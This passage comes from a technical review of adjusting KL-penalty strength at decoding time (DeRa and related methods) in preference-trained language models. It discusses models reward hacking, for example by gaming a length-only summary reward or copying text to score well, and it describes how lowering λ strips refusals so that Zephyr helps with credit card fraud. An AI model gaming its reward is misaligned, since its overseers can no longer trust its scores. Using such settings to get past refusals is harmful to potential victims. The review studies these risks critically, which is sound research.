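| TruthfulQA | 56.37 | 57.26 | 58.44 | 59.59 | 61.05 |
| Arena-Hard | 8.3 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.43 | 8.17 | 8.21 | 8.48 | 8.51 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.01 | 7.53 | 6.70 | 5.94 | 5.58 |

No single λ is best for this model on every task. It does best at mathematics with no preference training, and its truthfulness keeps improving up to λ = 2. Its responses in the second turn of a conversation are best at λ = 0.5 and get much worse as λ rises further.

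The pattern does not hold for every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the same preference data, GSM8K rose from 57.01 at λ = 0 to 60.65 at λ = 1, then fell to 54.74 at λ = 2. The second-turn score was highest at λ = 1.5. Truthfulness again rose throughout, from 54.29 to 61.07. Mathematics therefore does not always need a strong penalty. The best value depends on the model as well as the task, so a developer has to measure it.

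Zhu and colleagues trace the second-turn decline to the preference data, which contain only single-turn exchanges. In one example, a model solves a puzzle about five executives' parked cars. When it is then asked to list the car colours from last to first, it ignores the puzzle and lists colours popular with car buyers, starting with black and white. The model gets the order right when the request mentions "the above passage". Another round of supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn dialogues reduced the decline, bringing the second-turn score at λ = 2 to 7.06.

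Changing λ between turns also helped. The second-turn score was 7.71 with λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second, compared with 5.58 when λ stayed at 2. This directly supports Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the strength could vary by prompt or task. The exact values mean little, though, because Zhu and colleagues tried 16 combinations with a second-turn λ of 0.7 or less, and the scores ranged from 7.18 to 7.71 in no clear order. Differences of a few tenths on this benchmark are probably noise, including the gap between the two Zephyr models.

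### Long and short reasoning

With InRa, the later version of CLM, Zhu and colleagues used λ to control how long a model reasons. They started from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used supervised fine-tuning to train the added layer on short solutions, so λ here does not represent a KL penalty. The model reasons at length at λ = 0 and answers briefly at λ = 1.

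The best setting depended on how hard the problems were. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 shortened the answers by 38 per cent, measured in tokens, and lowered accuracy only from 87.83 to 86.40 per cent. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the same change shortened them by only 18 per cent and lowered accuracy from 51.67 to 42.92 per cent. A service could reasonably use 0.5 for routine questions and 0 for difficult ones.

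Answer length and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped abruptly between λ = 0.5 and 0.75, although Zhu and colleagues call the control smooth. The average answer shrank from 8,718 tokens to 712, and accuracy fell from 42.92 to 11.25 per cent. A developer who tested only the two ends and assumed a gradual change would badly misjudge the settings in between.

They also tried a negative λ, which pushes the model away from short answers. At λ = −0.25, accuracy rose by an average of about four points across MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Most of this came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 36.67 to 44.17 per cent. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of this size could come from a handful of them, even though the model attempted each one eight times. The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved on all three sets at λ = −0.33, which makes it less likely that the gain was pure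 chance.

Extrapolation in the usual direction stopped helping sooner. When Zhu and colleagues applied TrRa to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, it scored 41.25 per cent on AIME 2024 at λ = 1.5, slightly above the 37.50 per cent of the aligned model used in the mixture. At λ = 10 the score fell to 29.58 per cent, about the same as the reference model's.

### A different strength for each comparison

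The best strength may also vary within a single training set. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses Liu and colleagues' formula during DPO training to set β separately for each pair of answers. At each step, the method treats the current model as the best solution at the current β. It combines this model with the reference model to estimate the models that slightly weaker and stronger penalties would produce, then uses these estimates to choose β for each pair. The batch average of the chosen values becomes the starting β for the next step.

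The token rule should be accurate here because the changes in β are small. The method still depends on the current model being the best solution at its β, which is least plausible early in training.

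## What the adjustment can and cannot do about reward hacking and unsafe answers

Liu and colleagues treat the KL penalty as a guard against reward hacking. They ran two tests that bear on whether changing the penalty's strength after training can undo the damage reward hacking causes.

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately used a bad reward. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small Google model, on XSum, a set of news articles with short summaries, then aligned the model at β = 0.1. A summary earned 0 if it was 40 to 50 tokens long and −1 otherwise, whatever its content. As λ rose, DeRa and the retrained models both hit the target length more often, with similar distributions of summary length. But PaLM 2 preferred their summaries to the SFT model's less and less often. Liu and colleagues point out that a model could earn the full reward by copying the article and cutting it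 off at the right length.

DeRa therefore fails in the same way as the retrained models, as expected of an accurate approximation. A developer who chose λ by reward alone would pick the highest value and get the worst summaries.

The second test used a more realistic reward. The task was to rewrite a list of arguments for and against a proposal as natural prose, without adding new ones. Liu and colleagues trained one PaLM 2 model as the reward model on texts that people had checked for invented content, and aligned a second PaLM 2 at β = 0.1. Given one faithful and one unfaithful text, the reward model would score the faithful one higher almost 99 per cent of the time.

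Liu and coauthors show results for a prompt that lists two arguments about cancelling student loans through bankruptcy. At λ = 0.011, which is almost the reference model, the answer adds claims that were not on the list, such as that student debt hits low-income borrowers hardest. At λ = 2, the model gives the two listed arguments in readable prose. At λ = 5, it copies them word for word, with stray characters in between. Copying reliably earns this reward because copied text contains nothing new. The reward model's accuracy doesn't prevent this, since its training labels covered invented content but not readability.

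The stray characters may come instead from errors in the aligned model's logits, which a large λ magnifies. Liu and colleagues report no retrained model for this task, so it is unclear whether a weaker penalty alone would garble the text. The test also consists of single answers to one prompt, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

### A faulty reward at different strengths

A small calculation shows why a moderate λ can help when the reward is faulty. Suppose a model can give three answers: an ordinary one, a good one, and a hacking one that the reward model badly overrates. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their scaled rewards, r/β, are 0, 2 and 4, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The mixture formula then gives these results:

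| λ | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Hacking answer | Average scaled reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 1.66 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 3.62 | −0.70 |

The reward keeps rising as λ increases, but the true value peaks at about λ = 0.6 and then falls. The aligned model, at λ = 1, is slightly worse than the reference model. A developer who had only these two models could get a better one by setting λ to 0.5.

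Even at that setting, the hacking answer has a probability of 6 per cent, up from 1 per cent originally. Any λ above zero raises its odds relative to the good answer, because the reward model gives it a higher score. Changing λ scales the whole reward and can't correct one part of it. Correcting the reward would help far more. If the hacking answer had a scaled reward of 0 instead of 4, the average true value at λ = 2 would be 0.84.

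The developer also needs the last column of the table to know that 0.5 is a good choice, and that column can't be obtained from the two models or the reward. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the strength with a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings or an automated evaluator. This measure must not share the reward model's errors. If both overrate long answers, for example, the developer will tend to choose a λ that makes answers too long. But the measure doesn't have to be as robust as a training reward, because picking the best of a few settings exploits its errors much less than thousands of training steps would.

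Image examples provide some evidence that a low λ can reverse reward hacking in practice. Manujith and colleagues trained an SDXL model with a very weak penalty, β = 500, and it showed signs of reward hacking. They then set λ = 0.25 to imitate β = 2,000, and in their examples the images regained the detail and style of those from a model trained at β = 2,000. Raising λ above 1 produced artefacts like those of reward hacking. They caution that an imitation can look different from the retrained model's image even when the scores match.

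### Doubts about the penalty itself

In the three-answer example, at least one regularization strength improves on the reference model. Research on KL penalties in general gives reasons to doubt that such a strength always exists, or that the penalty causes the improvement when one does.

The oldest of these studies, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), predates DeRa. It used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. Gao and his colleagues trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to predict the large model's preferences, and then optimized a language model against them. The large model's scores for the language model's answers rose at first and later fell. With a KL penalty, the language model scored higher on the reward models it was optimized against at a given distance from its starting point, but no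 higher on the large one, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer could get the same protection by keeping a copy of the model from earlier in training. Adding preference data helped more reliably, raising the large model's score and reducing over-optimization.

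*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows the same problem in DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Win rates rose and then fell with distance from the reference model, the same kind of curve as in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. A correction for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

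*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection, again to the penalty and not to DeRa. It proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the reference model gives a useless answer with a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model scores it at one million. Raising its probability to one in 100,000 adds about 10 to the average reward but less than 0.0001 to the KL divergence. Users gain nothing, because almost all the answers stay the same. With heavy-tailed errors, there are always more such answers to exploit, so a model can reach any average reward within any KL limit.

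If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, in an idealised case where quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. But they doubt that the errors are independent of quality, because independence would leave the over-optimization in earlier experiments unexplained. Ordinary reward hacking also doesn't need extreme errors. The length reward in Liu and colleagues' first test takes only two values, so it can't be heavy-tailed, and quality still fell.

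Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak where the preference data are thin. It lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. They add a second penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster as an answer becomes more likely than under the reference model. This limits that factor to roughly 1 + R/β. In the three-answer example, at the strength that corresponds to λ = 2, the combined penalty would hold the hacking answer's probability to about 7 per cent instead of 84, and the average true value would be 0.22 instead of −0.70.

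They also construct a case in which no β works well for DPO. The reference model gives half its probability to a decent answer, and equally small shares to an excellent answer and a bad one. If neither of the last two appears in the preference data, the data provides no basis for choosing between them, and training may favour the bad one. In a version with ten comparisons, DPO at β = 0.1 could raise the bad answer's probability from 5 per cent to 94 per cent, while the new method at the same β would raise it to 26 per cent. A much larger β avoids this, but leaves the model too close to the reference.

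With data like these, DeRa could find only the least bad strength. It couldn't adjust the new penalty either, because its mixture formula holds only for KL. The new method also requires choosing β, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value from data.

### Reward hacking during generation

Reward hacking can also arise without any further training. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. The larger n is, the more likely it is that the reward model overrates the chosen answer. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this method and softer versions that choose at random but favour high scores. They do not discuss DeRa in the main text, but their central theorem also covers the exact mixtures that DeRa approximates. Under this theorem,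 as the strength rises, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

If so, a developer could stop a sweep over λ at the first peak. But the theorem is too general as stated. If we add a fourth answer to the example above, with a reference probability of one in a million, a scaled reward of 6 and a true value of 1, the average true value first rises, then falls to about −0.69 at λ = 2, then climbs to 0.88 by λ = 6. The conclusion does hold if true quality rises with the reward up to some point and falls beyond it, which may describe many cases of hacking fairly well.

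Khalaf and colleagues need a sample of answers with both reward scores and true quality scores to find the peak, much as a developer using DeRa needs a separate measure. In a simulation where the reward model misjudged only the top 5 per cent of answers, well-tuned soft selection scored about 10 per cent higher on true quality than best-of-n once n reached about 50. When the reward always conflicted with true quality, the reference model itself was the best choice.

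Two studies from 2026 also concern best-of-n rather than DeRa. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems first rose and then fell as n grew. The researchers prevented the fall with a form of pessimism, which means distrusting high scores that rest on little evidence. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests softer selection among 75 candidates in models that control robots. Here too, adjusting the strength helped modestly. The unsteered model completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely, and the better settings raised that figure by eight to nine points. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single strength was best on both measures for every type of error.

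Liu and colleagues can reasonably reply that they offer a way to find a good strength with less compute and do not claim to repair the reward. Most of these objections apply to the penalty that developers already use, whether they tune it with DeRa or by retraining. The objections do weaken the paper's premise that a large enough β mitigates reward hacking, because a larger β also suppresses the improvements that the reward gets right. If no strength is acceptable, developers could at least see signs of this in a quick sweep with DeRa before they do several training runs.

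### Refusals at low λ

Lowering λ weakens everything preference training added, including refusals. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this by asking Zephyr-7b for help with credit card fraud. At λ = 0 the model complies. At λ = 1/6 it includes a disclaimer that it does not condone crime but still gives a general overview. At λ = 1 it advises against the idea and warns of the legal consequences. At λ = 10 it still gives a warning, but words run together and the text becomes incoherent.

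The tone of the answers changed before the substance did, so a check that looked only for disclaimers would have wrongly counted the answer at λ = 1/6 as a refusal. One prompt can't show how often the model complies at each λ, and Liu and colleagues report no larger test on harmful requests.

Using a low λ against reward hacking has a serious drawback. If preference training has made a model both flattering and careful about crime, reducing λ to remove the flattery will also make the model less careful. The version of the formula for several rewards could separate the two, with a fixed strength for harmlessness and an adjustable one for style, but it requires training and running an extra aligned model.

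### Who should set λ

Zhu and colleagues want to let users set λ, as many services already let them set temperature. They argue that the best strength depends on a person's culture, ethics and preferences, so no single value can suit everyone. In their later paper, they add the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025. Users who disliked the flattery might have been able to reduce it themselves if the model had been adjustable.

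The comparison with temperature is much less convincing for requests that could harm other people. Someone who wants help with fraud will choose whatever λ provides it, and the victims have no say. Users' tastes differ, which is a good reason to let them adjust the tone or length of answers. But the same λ also lets them weaken refusals, and differences in taste are a poor reason to allow that.

None of these papers examines the problem closely. In their impact statement, Liu and colleagues mention the aim of safe and harmless responses, but not that a low λ can defeat it. Zhu and colleagues write in the later paper that they need not highlight any particular consequence for society. Manujith and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper alignment may increase the risk of misuse.

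A sensible compromise would be to let users change λ only within a range that developers have tested on harmful requests. Developers would need to test settings throughout the range, since behaviour can change abruptly between two values, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models.

Developers can enforce such a range only on models they run themselves. Open-weight releases often include both models that DeRa needs, so anyone who downloads them can choose any λ. Closed services generally provide neither the reference model nor full logits, so the provider decides whether users can adjust λ.

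For open models, DeRa adds little risk at λ = 0, because a person who wants no refusals can already run the reference model. Intermediate settings matter more, because a model might refuse less often there while keeping much of the helpfulness it gained in preference training. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether Zephyr has a range of settings where this happens, or how wide that range is.
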